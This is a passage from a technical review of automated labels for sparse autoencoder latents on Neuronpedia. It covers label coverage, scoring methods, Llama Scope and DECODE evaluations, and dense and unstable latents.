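The method that followed in June 2025 gives the explainer much more information about output. Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* is an attempt to reproduce the labelling that Anthropic used for attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how latents combine to produce a model's next token. The explainer receives four things:

- the tokens on which the latent fires most strongly
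- the token that comes immediately after each of them
- the ten output tokens that the latent promotes most
- excerpts of 24 tokens around each peak

If the following tokens share a pattern, the explainer should answer with "say" followed by the pattern. The prompt also forbids padding such as "words related to", and software tidies the answer afterwards.

*Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) compares two labelling methods on latent 14110 of the layer 20 transcoder in Gemma 2 2B. With the older method, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled the latent "citation numbers". The new method used the token after each peak activation, which was always "8", and produced the label "say 8".

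The new label is more specific, but the evidence doesn't fully support it. The latent's promoted tokens were unrelated to the number 8. The latent may still make "8" more likely through the five layers that follow, or it may only fire where an 8 happens to come next. Steering could help settle this, because if the label is right, raising the latent's activation should make the model write "8" more often.

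The older method described latent 5943 in layer 21 as a mixture of locations, political words and code. The new method labelled it "cities" because all its top promoted tokens were cities. Someone reading that label would probably expect the latent to fire on the names of cities, but the evidence is that it makes the model more likely to produce them. The old label may even have been a fair description of the texts that activate the latent. "Say cities" would have been clearer, but the method reserves that form for patterns in the tokens that follow a peak.

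Short labels are easier to read in an attribution graph, where dozens may appear at once. The label for latent 11060, also in layer 21, went from a 23-word description to "sounds". Lin thinks the old description was wordy and partly inaccurate.

Lin acknowledges that the method may do worse on subtle patterns that extend over longer texts, because it aims for brevity and often works from lists of tokens instead of their full context. As of June 2025, Lin had not found a latent where this was evident. This is only mildly reassuring, because finding such a mistake would require longer texts than the explainer sees. Its excerpts are even shorter than EleutherAI's 32-token examples, which are already too short to show any dependence on much earlier text.

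A simpler version, Neuronpedia's *np_max-act*, leaves out the promoted tokens. For latent 8497 in the layer 3 transcoder, Neuronpedia's label from this version, "download", loses very little compared with its older label, 'the word "download" and its variants'.

### The general method

Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* method keeps the 24-token excerpts and the lists of tokens but gives the explainer model fewer instructions and examples. It relies more on the explainer's own ability, and Neuronpedia recommends using it with Gemini 2.0 Flash or a better model. Two of the three labels for latent 11515 come from this method.

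Even with the same method, different models can write different labels. On Neuronpedia, latent 26 in layer 16 of Gemma 2 2B has an older label about dates and numerical references. Using the general method, Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled it 'Dates with the day "1"' and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled it "dates in July". Both labels might come from the same few examples of 1 July, but a date such as 14 July would fit only the second. Testing the latent on a few dates would take a minute or two and could show which label fits better.

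The method has also produced some defective labels. For latent 262094 in a transcoder for the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote out its reasoning instead of a label. It restated the instruction to use 3 to 20 words, continued for hundreds more, and stopped mid-sentence. Neuronpedia stored the whole text as the label. A check on length alone would have caught it before publication. Another latent in the same dictionary is labelled "study what", displayed with an excerpt that names a restaurant in Modena. Other labels look usable, such as "browser developer tools" and "legal representation".

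### How many latents have labels

A dictionary on Neuronpedia may have no labels, or labels without scores. The site does not publish counts of labels or scores for any of the three suites.

In March 2025, *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reported that the whole site had more than 60 million latents and other units, from 11 models, and more than 50 million labels. If the true totals were close to these figures, at least one unit in six had no label, and the share would be higher if many units had several labels. Most of the labels probably belonged to Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, whose main dictionaries contain about 51 million latents.

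The newer methods cover only a small part of Gemma Scope. The first row below is the June 2025 run. The other rows come from Neuronpedia's November 2025 newsletter, *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, which announced new labels from the general method. The last column gives the total size of the dictionaries, so the number of latents with new labels may be lower.

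| Model | Site and width | Layers | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder, 16,384 | 16 to 25 | 163,840 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Residual stream, 16,384 and 65,536 | 16, 18, 20, 22, 24 | 409,600 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Residual stream, 16,384 and 131,072 | 24, 26, 28, 30, 32 | 737,280 |
| Gemma 2 9B, chat version | Residual stream, 16,384 and 131,072 | 9, 20, 31 | 442,368 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Residual stream, 131,072 | 10, 22, 34 | 393,216 |

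These 39 dictionaries hold about 2.1 million latents, or roughly 7% of the more than 30 million in Gemma Scope. Latents in the other dictionaries may have only an older label. For example, Neuronpedia lists only one label for latent 12512 in layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, "phrases related to scoring and performance metrics", which came from GPT-4o mini. Layers 16 and 18 got new labels but layer 17 did not, so anyone comparing labels across layers needs to check that the same method produced them.

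Neuronpedia has labels for Llama Scope dictionaries of both widths, but the total number is unknown. Latent 993 in the narrower layer 2 dictionary has one label, about places where a text discusses the concept of "explanation". Latent 119906 in the wider layer 17 dictionary has two, the first of which is "sentences that explain the purpose of a document". Both came from the older method with GPT-4o mini. The November 2025 update did not include Llama Scope.

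Coverage of Gemma Scope 2 is lower, partly because most of the suite was not on the site. In January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that Neuronpedia had pages for more than 64 million latents across all ten Gemma 3 models. The models have 376 layers in total, with 835,584 autoencoder latents per layer, so the suite has about 314 million latents before counting transcoders and the second sparsity setting. Neuronpedia therefore hosted at most about a fifth of the suite.

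Labels were still missing for some of the models in January, and Chanin and colleagues expected to finish them by 14 February. The next newsletter, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026), came out in April and did not mention the labels. Neuronpedia had no labels for latents 26 and 100 in the layer 2 transcoder with 16,384 latents for the chat version of Gemma 3 4B. The page for latent 100 dates from May 2026 or later, since its menu links to a tool released that month. The labelling run had therefore not reached every latent three months after the expected completion date, though two latents are too few to show that the whole dictionary lacks labels.

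Neuronpedia has claimed complete coverage for dictionaries outside the three suites. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, list 14 newer ones, for models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, and state that all of them have labels.

### Missing scores and public exports

Scores are harder to find than labels. Neuronpedia shows "No Scores" beside the label of latent 13378 in layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, which responds to the word "label". The same notice appears for two latents from the chat version of Gemma 3 27B, labelled "concept definitions" and "at least 6 months". Three latents are too few to estimate what share of labels have scores.

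Neuronpedia does have software to score the labels. Its labelling and scoring server uses EleutherAI's delphi, according to the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms. But scoring is a separate job, and at EleutherAI's prices it costs far more than writing the labels. Scores were more central to the site in 2023, when it ran a game in which people wrote descriptions of GPT-2 neurons. Lin reports more than 10,000 entries, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's descriptions. For the suites, visitors usually can't infer anything about a label's quality from a missing score.

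Readers can count the exact coverage from Neuronpedia's data. Neuronpedia's *API and Exports* offers complete downloads for some dictionaries, with others to follow, and the site can usually prepare a missing one within 48 hours of a request. Its API also provides labels and activations. By October 2026, the site held more than five terabytes of data, according to Neuronpedia.

For each dictionary, the calculation is

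coverage = latents with at least one label / width

Counting labels instead of latents would count latent 11515 three times. Counting only the latents that have a scored label would give the scored share. A researcher who loads the data into a local copy of Neuronpedia should check that the download finished, because the import tool does not detect missing parts, and an incomplete file would make coverage look lower than it is.

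## How Llama Scope's authors graded a sample of latents

Llama Scope (He et al., 2024) estimated how many latents have a meaning that a label could capture by having GPT-4o read examples for 768 of them. GPT-4o found no discernible pattern in about 10%. The grading didn't test labels, so it doesn't show that the other 90% have good ones. When other researchers later tested the published labels on new sentences, only about three in ten passed.

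### The rubric and the sample

For each latent, GPT-4o read the 20 contexts with the strongest activations. It wrote a description and also graded how consistent the contexts were:

| Grade | What the contexts show |
|---|---|
| 5 | A clear pattern with no exceptions |
| 4 | A clear pattern with one or two exceptions |
| 3 | A clear overall pattern, but quite a few contexts that don't fit |
| 2 | A broad theme with little structure |
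| 1 | No discernible pattern |

The sample contained 128 latents from each of six dictionaries, which covered three layers (7, 15 and 23) and two training methods. Each dictionary had 32,768 latents, the smaller of the suite's two widths. He et al. also checked a subset by hand, and their judgements agreed with GPT-4o's.

A share of 10% means about 77 latents. The margin of error from sampling is about 2 percentage points for the whole sample and 5 for any one dictionary, so the figure is a reasonable average but a poor basis for comparing layers. The sample also covers very little of the suite. At most three of the six graded dictionaries can be among the 256 released, because Llama Scope has only one narrow dictionary for each site and layer, all trained the same way.

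### What the 10% leaves out

GPT-4o returns only a number when grading, and the grading prompt doesn't include the description it wrote. Replacing every description with nonsense would therefore still leave 10% of latents at grade 1. The strongest examples for the "buffer" latent in Gemma 2 9B all concern buffers, so the latent could earn a 5 even though a label based on those examples misses "buff" and "Buffy".

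The 10% also includes only latents with the lowest grade. A grade 2 latent has a broad theme with little structure, so it is not much use to someone looking for a particular concept. A catalogue would need a stricter cutoff, perhaps grade 4, and more latents would fail it.

The choice of contexts probably lowers the figure too. About 50 latents are active on an average token, so the average latent in a narrow dictionary fires on about 0.15% of tokens. That would be about 4,700 of the 3.1 million tokens Neuronpedia used for Llama Scope, and the 20 strongest contexts would cover less than half a percent of those 4,700. The Llama Scope paper acknowledges the limits of judging a latent by its top activations. Weaker activations are usually harder to interpret, though the "leftover food" latent shows that strong examples can also reveal a real pattern that is hard to see in random ones.

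It is also unclear how readily GPT-4o gives a grade of 1. One test would be to show it sets of 20 contexts, each context from a different latent. If it gave many of these sets a 2 or better, the true share of latents without a pattern would be above 10%.

Latents that never fire have no contexts to grade. Llama Scope separately reports that about 10% of latents stayed inactive over 100,000 tokens. Not all of these are dead, because a latent that fires on average once per 100,000 tokens has a 37% chance of not firing in a sample that size. If this inactive rate and the grading results held for the same dictionary, then out of 100 latents, 10 would have no examples, 9 would have examples but no pattern, and 81 would have at least a broad theme.

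Llama Scope graded latents only from narrow dictionaries. Results from Gemma 2 9B suggest that wide dictionaries have more latents with too few examples, but that the rest are at least as easy to label. In the 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used, about 10% of latents fired fewer than 200 times in the dictionary with 16,384 latents, compared with 30% in the one with 131,072. Among the latents they could score, the wider dictionary had higher medians, 0.76 against 0.73 on fuzzing and 0.74 against 0.70 on detection. If Llama Scope is similar, sampling its wide dictionaries would have turned up more latents without labels, but not necessarily more with bad labels.

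A latent at grade 1 may still do something useful in the model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, study latents in Llama-3.1-8B and two Gemma models through their weights, without example texts. They check whether a latent's encoder direction matches a coherent group of input tokens and whether its decoder direction promotes a coherent group of output tokens. In Llama, matches with input tokens become negligible after the first third of the layers. The cutoffs for output tokens are medians at layer 20, so at most half of that layer's latents can pass. A smaller share passes in earlier layers.

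Most latents around layer 15 therefore match no clear group of tokens on either side, at least by these cutoffs. Liu and Deng point out that such a latent can still affect which earlier tokens the next attention layer draws on. Even if it did this reliably, the contexts where it activates most strongly might have little in common. But GPT-4o found some pattern in most of the latents it graded, which suggests that many of the patterns depend on the surrounding text, not just individual words.

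### EleutherAI's scores for the same language model

EleutherAI used detection and fuzzing to score labels for Llama 3.1 8B, but the labels were for dictionaries it trained itself, not Llama Scope's. The table gives the medians from Paulo and colleagues, with the interquartile range in brackets.

| Units labelled | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama residual stream, 262,000 latents | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 0.83 (0.68–0.85) |
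| Llama MLP output, 262,000 latents | 0.79 (0.69–0.86) | 0.79 (0.64–0.85) |
| Gemma 2 9B residual stream, 131,072 latents | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
| Llama neurons, 32 most active per token | 0.55 (0.51–0.62) | 0.53 (0.50–0.59) |

The neurons score barely better than random labels, so the dictionaries make Llama much easier to label. But the residual-stream detection scores vary widely. A quarter of the labels score between 0.83 and 0.85, and another quarter score 0.68 or less, which is weak for a test against random texts.

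Even so, 0.68 is well above what labels for an untrained dictionary usually score, so fewer than a quarter of EleutherAI's Llama labels can score that low. This is compatible with 10% of latents having no pattern, but it doesn't confirm that figure, because a clear latent with a poor label would also score badly.

The comparison with Gemma favours Llama because EleutherAI trained its Llama dictionaries on RedPajama-v2 and took the test texts from the same collection, whereas Google DeepMind trained the Gemma dictionaries on other text. Using text closer to the training data barely raised Gemma's scores, so the choice of text probably explains only a small part of the gap. The dictionaries also differ in width. The paper gives 262,000 latents for the Llama dictionaries in its results and its list of released labels, but 65,000 in an appendix. If 262,000 is right, they are twice as wide as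 Llama Scope's widest and eight times as wide as the ones GPT-4o graded.

### Testing the published labels on new sentences

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) tested Llama Scope's labels more directly in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. They checked the labels shown on Neuronpedia in two ways. Their sample had 2,560 latents from the narrow dictionaries, 40 per layer from the residual stream and 40 per layer from the MLP output.

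The input test checks whether a label predicts what activates the latent. Gemini 1.5 Pro used the label to write five sentences that should activate the latent and five neutral ones. Gur-Arieh's team ran all ten through Llama and recorded the latent's highest activation in each. The label passed if the average of these highest activations was greater for the first five sentences than for the neutral ones.

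The output test checks whether the label describes what the latent makes the model write. The researchers had Llama continue open-ended prompts such as "I think" while they held the latent's activation at a high value, then did the same with two random latents. They gave a judge model the label and the three sets of continuations and asked it to pick the set that matched the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

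These are the pass rates for residual-stream latents, with results for Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B for comparison:

| Test | Llama Scope | Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 30.3% | 56.6% |
| Output | 71.8% | 49.2% |

A 30% pass rate on the input test is better than it looks, because an unrelated label would pass less than half the time. If the latent doesn't fire on any of the ten sentences, the averages are equal and the label fails. Suppose each sentence has 20 tokens and the latent fires on 0.15% of tokens, independently of the text. It would then fire somewhere in the ten sentences about 26% of the time, and an unrelated label would pass in half of those cases, or about 13% overall.

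The result is still poor for a catalogue. For seven labels in ten, sentences written to match the label activated the latent no more than neutral sentences did. Labels that are too broad tend to fail this way. If a latent activates only on one kind of verb and its label is "verbs", five new sentences full of verbs may all fail to activate it. The same label might still score well in a detection test with random texts.

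The finding that 90% of latents have a pattern is compatible with only 30% of labels passing the input test. GPT-4o looked for a pattern in 20 existing contexts, whereas a label passes the input test only if another model can use it to write new text that activates the latent. The samples also differ, since Gur-Arieh and colleagues covered every layer and the 2024 grading covered three.

The output test suggests that many of the failed labels do contain some information. If the judge recognised the right continuations for a share k of the labels and guessed on the rest, its success rate would be

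k + (1 − k)/3 = 0.718

which gives k ≈ 0.58. So for roughly 58% of the latents, the label helped identify the latent's effect, almost twice the share that passed the input test. This is only a rough estimate, because Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy. They also warn that a simple pass or fail on the input test may oversimplify how latents behave.

When GPT-4o mini wrote labels using the tokens each latent promotes as well as its activating examples, the pass rate on Llama Scope's input test rose from 30.3% to 36.9%. With the same evidence, the Gemma labels reached 66.9%. The gap between the suites therefore can't come from Neuronpedia's Llama labels being unusually poor. It must come from the latents or from how the test works on the two models, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

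These figures suggest that a Llama Scope latent often won't fire on new sentences that fit its label, so checking a label with a few such sentences matters more for Llama Scope than for Gemma Scope.

### Llama Scope R1

The Fudan group later released Llama Scope R1, a set of residual-stream dictionaries with 32,768 latents each, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. DeepSeek made that model by training Llama-3.1-8B further on reasoning written by its R1 model. Neuronpedia's *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* lists the release under February 2025. The 10% figure doesn't apply to these dictionaries because the 2024 grading came before them.

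The R1 dictionaries were also trained on different text. Judging by the configuration names on Neuronpedia, the one at layer 23 was trained on equal amounts of general web text and OpenR1-Math, a collection of maths problems with worked solutions. The configuration for one layer 15 dictionary lists 800 million tokens of OpenR1-Math and no web text.

According to Neuronpedia, GPT-4o mini labelled latent 890 in that layer 15 dictionary "references to mathematical problems or competitions". If the explainer's examples also came from maths problems, this label would fit nearly every text in the collection, whatever made the latent fire. A useful test would need other maths problems on which the latent does not fire, because random web pages would be too easy to reject.

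Labels in this release also come from more than one explainer. Neuronpedia records that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the label "URLs or references to external resources" for latent 8332 in a layer 11 dictionary. Two R1 labels may therefore differ in wording because different explainers wrote them, not because the latents differ.

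## How many labels hold up in one complete dictionary

The paper *DECODE* reports that 45 to 51% of the 16,384 latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary have sound labels. Three interpretability researchers each judged only about 100 latents by hand and used a classifier for the rest, so the result is much less certain than if they had judged them all by hand.

### Three labels per latent and five categories

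The dictionary covers the residual stream at layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, about three quarters of the way through the model. For each latent, the experts saw 20 activating examples, five from each quarter of its activation range, and three labels. Llama 3.1 70B wrote one label from those 20 examples. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the other two, which came from Neuronpedia and were based on different evidence. Each label also had fuzzing, detection and embedding scores, for a total of nine scores per latent.

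The experts sorted the latents into five categories:

| Category | Meaning | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels fit the pattern in the examples | No fault |
| Missed syntax | The labels leave out a surface pattern, such as a shared part of a word | Explainer |
| Missed context | The labels leave out a shared topic, domain or tone | Explainer |
| Noisy activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | Dictionary |
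| Incoherent splitting | Two latents divide one concept at an arbitrary boundary | Dictionary |

A better prompt might fix the explainer's faults, but no new label would fix the dictionary's.

Latents 13143 and 13256 are an example of incoherent splitting. The first fires on words that start with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but not on "state". The second fires only on "state". Its label, "references to 'state'", is accurate, so testing that latent alone would not reveal a problem. The gap is noticeable only when someone compares examples from both latents.

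The experts first compared pairs of latents with similar directions (cosine similarity of at least 0.40 by default) to find incoherent splitting. They then decided whether the labels of the remaining latents fit, and finally looked for the cause of each failure.

### Measuring agreement between explainers

Nobody knows the correct label for a latent, so *DECODE* uses agreement between the three explainers as a partial substitute. Software cuts each label into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each group k gets a score:

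S_k = (E_k − 1)/(N − 1) × Σw

N is the number of explainers, here three, and E_k is the number that contributed a phrase to the group. Each phrase has a weight w of 1 divided by the number of phrases its explainer wrote, so a wordy explainer counts no more than a brief one. The sum covers the phrases in the group. The latent's consensus is then

S = (1/N) × ΣS_k

Suppose each of three explainers offers one phrase, and two of the phrases match. The matching pair scores (2 − 1)/(3 − 1) × 2 = 1, and the unmatched phrase scores 0 because E_k − 1 is 0. The consensus is 1/3, or 0.33. If all three phrases matched, the consensus would be 1.

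High consensus doesn't prove that a label is right, because all three explainers can make the same mistake. Low consensus doesn't necessarily mean the labels are wrong, since the explainers worked from different evidence and may each have described a different part of what the latent does.

The phrases also influenced one of the three experts. For latent 10361, the explainers' shared phrase was "missing". Expert 2 read it before the examples, found few matches and rejected the labels, but accepted them after noticing paraphrases such as "citation omitted". Expert 2 reversed two other rejections in the same way. *DECODE* treats all three cases as anchoring, in which a suggestion read first influences later judgement. The other two experts formed their own view from the examples first and showed no such effect.

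### How a classifier sorted the rest

The experts gave 138, 167 and 168 manual labels in sessions of about two hours. Some labels applied to pairs of latents and others were only intermediate decisions, so they assigned final categories by hand to 88, 85 and 106 latents, at most 0.65% of the dictionary in each case.

A support vector machine, a classifier that separates groups of labelled cases by the widest possible gap, sorted the remaining latents. It judged each label from 11 numbers summarising the scores, the latent's activations and the agreement between explainers. Its inputs did not include the text of the labels or examples, so it could extend an expert's judgement only to latents with similar numbers.

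The tool also selected which latents to show the experts. It began with typical cases, moved on to those for which the classifier's output was least certain, and ended with those that two other types of classifier classified differently. The latents judged by hand are therefore not a random sample, although this is a sensible way to train a classifier on few labels.

These are the totals after the classifier had finished:

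| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 (51%) | 7,567 (46%) | 7,319 (45%) |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 (43%) | 7,369 (45%) | 7,613 (46%) |
| Missed syntax | 70 (0.4%) | 1,187 (7%) | 820 (5%) |
| Missed context | 731 (4%) | 243 (1%) | 590 (4%) |
| Incoherent splitting | 57 (0.3%) | 18 (0.1%) | 42 (0.3%) |

The experts' totals are close for the two large categories, but Expert 2 has 17 times as many cases of missed syntax as Expert 1. The boundaries of the small categories were based on very few examples. Each expert had hand-labelled only two or three latents as missed context.

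The share of noisy latents is more than four times the 10% of Llama Scope latents in which GPT-4o found no pattern. Much of that gap may come from the examples, since GPT-4o saw only the strongest activations and the experts saw the full range. A noisy latent may still be useful. *DECODE* acknowledges that latents with several meanings, and output latents, may need separate categories. A latent that depends on text before the start of the excerpt would also look noisy.

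### How reliable the sorting is

To check the results, one of the researchers behind the tool spent about eight hours categorising the 233 latents that at least one expert had given a final category by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 also labelled these latents, and the researcher read its reasons before settling on each category. The resulting reference set reflects one person's judgement, made with more time than the experts had.

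The measure of success was macro-F1. For a single category,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

where P is the share of latents placed in the category that belong there, and R (recall) is the share of those belonging there that the method found. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the five categories, so the 11 latents with missed context count as much as the far more numerous well-explained ones.

| Method | Macro-F1 |
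|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, labels spread by the classifier | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| One expert, manual labels | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert, both kinds together | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts pooled | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts pooled | 0.62 |

The pooled experts' score of 0.62 is of little use for judging the dictionary as a whole. Every latent in the reference set has at least one manual label, so pooling all three experts removed the classifier's labels from the test. The reference set is 1.4% of the dictionary, and the rest depends entirely on the kind of label that scored 0.23 to 0.29. Those scores may be too low, because the tool picked many of the 233 latents for being hard to classify.

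The experts agreed moderately well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 to 0.66. They differed mainly in how strictly they separated well-explained latents from noisy ones, and that boundary determines the headline share. Each pair of experts also had only 16 to 25 manually labelled latents in common.

Automatic scores were worse at identifying noise. A rule based on the tool's default cut-offs classed 58% of the reference set's noisy latents as well explained and only 10% as noisy. The rule was lenient, since its cut-off for a sound label was an average score of 0.35, below the roughly 0.5 that guessing gives. A stricter cut-off would probably catch more noise but also reject more sound labels. Two of the experts largely ignored the scores, and Expert 2 consulted them but never changed a judgement because of them.

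### What this does to the headline share

The three experts' totals for sound labels differ by only 7 percentage points, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three used the same tool. By default, the tool puts latents with an average score below 0.35 in the group whose labels need revision. *DECODE* notes that this cut-off makes that group and the well-explained one roughly equal in size. The experts could change the cut-off or move a latent out of that group later, but a result near 50% may still partly reflect the default.

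The noisy share was also much higher with the classifier, at 43 to 46% of the full dictionary compared with 18 to 24% of the latents with a final category assigned by hand. The manual labels are not a random sample, so neither figure is a safe estimate. On the reference set, the experts' results recovered 67 to 87% of the noisy latents but only 55 to 75% of the well-explained ones, so the classifier may have rejected too many sound labels.

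It is fair to say that about half the labels in this dictionary hold up, but this estimate has no measured margin of error. The classifier's result for any particular latent isn't reliable.

A random sample would give a better estimate for about the same effort. The experts took 0.75 to 0.93 minutes to decide whether a latent's labels fit. At that speed, one person could judge 200 randomly chosen latents in about three hours and estimate the share of sound labels with a sampling margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Having several people judge the same 200 would also show how much the estimate depends on who is judging.

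### Dead and rarely firing latents

*DECODE* has no category for latents with too few examples to judge, and these are more common in wide dictionaries. For the Gemma 2 9B dictionaries with 131,072 latents, the counts by Paulo and colleagues give this breakdown:

| Activations in the sample | RedPajama-v2 | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 1% |
| Up to 200 | 15% | 14% |
| More than 200 | 70% | 85% |

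Nearly all of the latents that looked dead on RedPajama fired on the Pile, but about one latent in seven still fired so rarely that it had few examples, the same share as on RedPajama.

A latent this rare can still have learned something. Lieberum and colleagues trained each dictionary of this width on 8 billion tokens. A latent that fires once in 10 million tokens would have fired about 800 times during training, but a labelling sample of 10 million tokens would contain one example on average.

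Latents are more likely to fire rarely in a wider dictionary, because more of them share the same amount of activity. He et al. kept about 50 latents active per token in both widths of Llama Scope, so the average latent fires about a quarter as often in a wide dictionary as in a narrow one. They accepted that more than their usual 10% of latents might be inactive in wider dictionaries.

Rare latents lower the share of usable labels in a wide dictionary. If 70 to 85% of its latents fire often enough to label, and half of those labels are sound, then 35 to 43% of all its latents have a sound label. This estimate is rough because the 50% figure comes from a narrow dictionary, and latents in wide dictionaries tend to score slightly higher when they have enough examples.

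### Latents that fire too often

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied "dense" latents, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, in the narrow residual-stream dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Their figures for layer 25 imply about 105 dense latents, or 0.6% of the dictionary. But more than ten of them are active on an average token, so anyone looking up which latents fire on a particular word will often see them.

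Sun and colleagues identified six types:

| Type | What the latent tracks or does |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text |
| Meaningful word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
| Context-binding | The topic that is currently active in a particular text |
| Alphabet | Raises or lowers the probability of next tokens that start with a given letter |
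| Nullspace | Signals with little direct effect on the next token, some of which regulate how confident the model is |
| Principal component | The direction along which the model's activations vary most |

These types cover less than half of the dense latents, and the usual labelling method works badly even for those they cover. A 32-token excerpt doesn't show how far it is from the start of the text, so an explainer is unlikely to recognise a latent that tracks that distance. Detection is also difficult because few excerpts can be used as non-activating texts. If a latent fires on 10% of tokens at random, 97% of 32-token excerpts contain at least one activation.

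Latent 7541 in layer 12 appears to be a context-binding latent, and its labels depend on whether the examples come from one text or several. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote specific labels when all five examples came from one text, such as "References to the Beautiful Creatures book series" and, for a different text, "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music". It wrote vague labels when the five examples came from different texts, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". Each specific label could be accurate for its own text but wrong for the rest of the corpus.

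A steering experiment suggests that latent 7541 has no fixed topic. Its partner, latent 2009, points in nearly the opposite direction, and the two often swap when a text changes topic. Sun and colleagues had Gemma continue a text while they pushed its activations towards one latent or the other. A judge model then compared the continuation with passages on which each latent had fired. The comparison was inconclusive in 4% of cases when the passages came from the same text, and in 71% when they came from other texts. The pair may track the current topic, though Sun and colleagues can't rule out an abstract meaning that is hard to put into words.

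*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* had already reported opposite pairs in GPT-2. It found that the less frequent latent in each pair always seemed uninterpretable, and suggested that the dictionary's training had gone wrong. Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are a product of that training. They removed the directions of the dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new dictionary on the remainder. The new dictionary had almost no dense latents, whereas removing an equal number of ordinary latents had no such effect. This is good evidence that the dense activity comes from the language model, though it doesn't show that every dense latent has a clear meaning.

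McDougall and colleagues removed dense latents from Google DeepMind's newer suite, Gemma Scope 2, by adding a training penalty on frequent firing. No latent in the residual-stream dictionaries they examined fires on more than 10% of tokens. They also found that frequent latents are slightly less interpretable, so the penalty probably helps the average label score. But the penalty doesn't change Gemma itself, so any dense signals in the model must now either be spread over other latents or be missing from the reconstruction, and a catalogue of labels wouldn't show which.

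### Latents that do not recur when training is repeated

Training a dictionary again with different random starting weights produces some of the same latents and some new ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this by training 96 dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents, and all saw the same text in the same order. A latent counts as recurring in another dictionary if some latent there has a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. Its recurrence rate is

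p = (number of other dictionaries with a match) / 95

Latents with p of at least 0.95 count as stable, and those with p of at most 0.05 count as unstable. In the main comparison, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

Stable latents got better labels. Qwen3-32B wrote and tested labels for both groups, and perfect detection scores were about 4.5 times as frequent among stable latents. That ratio may make the difference in quality sound larger than it is, because each test used only 14 texts. A scorer that is right 95% of the time would get all 14 right in 49% of tests, and one that is right 85% of the time would do so in 10%. A 10-point gap in accuracy can therefore produce a ratio of nearly five.

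Stable and unstable latents also had different kinds of labels. Among labels with detection scores above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. A typical label is 'the substring "wr" at the start of words' for an unstable latent and 'the phrase "no longer" and related negated continuations' for a stable one. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the labels alone with 88% accuracy.

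Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Rarity alone probably doesn't explain their lower scores, since McDougall and colleagues found that rarer latents tend to be easier to interpret. Removing the unstable latents also damaged GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

As a group, unstable latents cover much the same region of activation space in every dictionary, so they aren't simply noise, but each training run divides that region differently. Similarly, any two perpendicular axes can describe positions on a flat map, and no pair is the correct one. A label may therefore describe an unstable latent accurately without naming a concept that the model uses.

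The problem looks smaller for Gemma. Gerasimov and colleagues trained their own dictionaries on three layers of Gemma 2 2B, where 0.5 to 4.2% of latents were unstable and 48 to 68% were stable. In GPT-2, 3 to 5% of latents were unstable in dictionaries of Gemma Scope's type, fewer than in the type used in the main test. In the main GPT-2 setting, training on more text reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

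Far fewer latents recur when dictionaries are trained on little text. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. They matched latents one-to-one and required a similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. For one type of dictionary, 2% of latents matched after 5 million tokens of training, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million.

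Label scores did not reflect this change. In many settings, the dictionaries trained on less text scored at least as well as the reference. For another type of dictionary, the average score was 0.703 after 5 million tokens and 0.712 after 500 million. A latent's best available match could still have an unrelated label. In one pair, the label in the small-data dictionary was about cancer and other medical topics, while the matching latent's label was about mathematical expressions and code. Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope on at least 4 billion tokens per dictionary, so these low recurrence rates don't apply to it. But a good average label score can't show that a second training run would produce the same catalogue.

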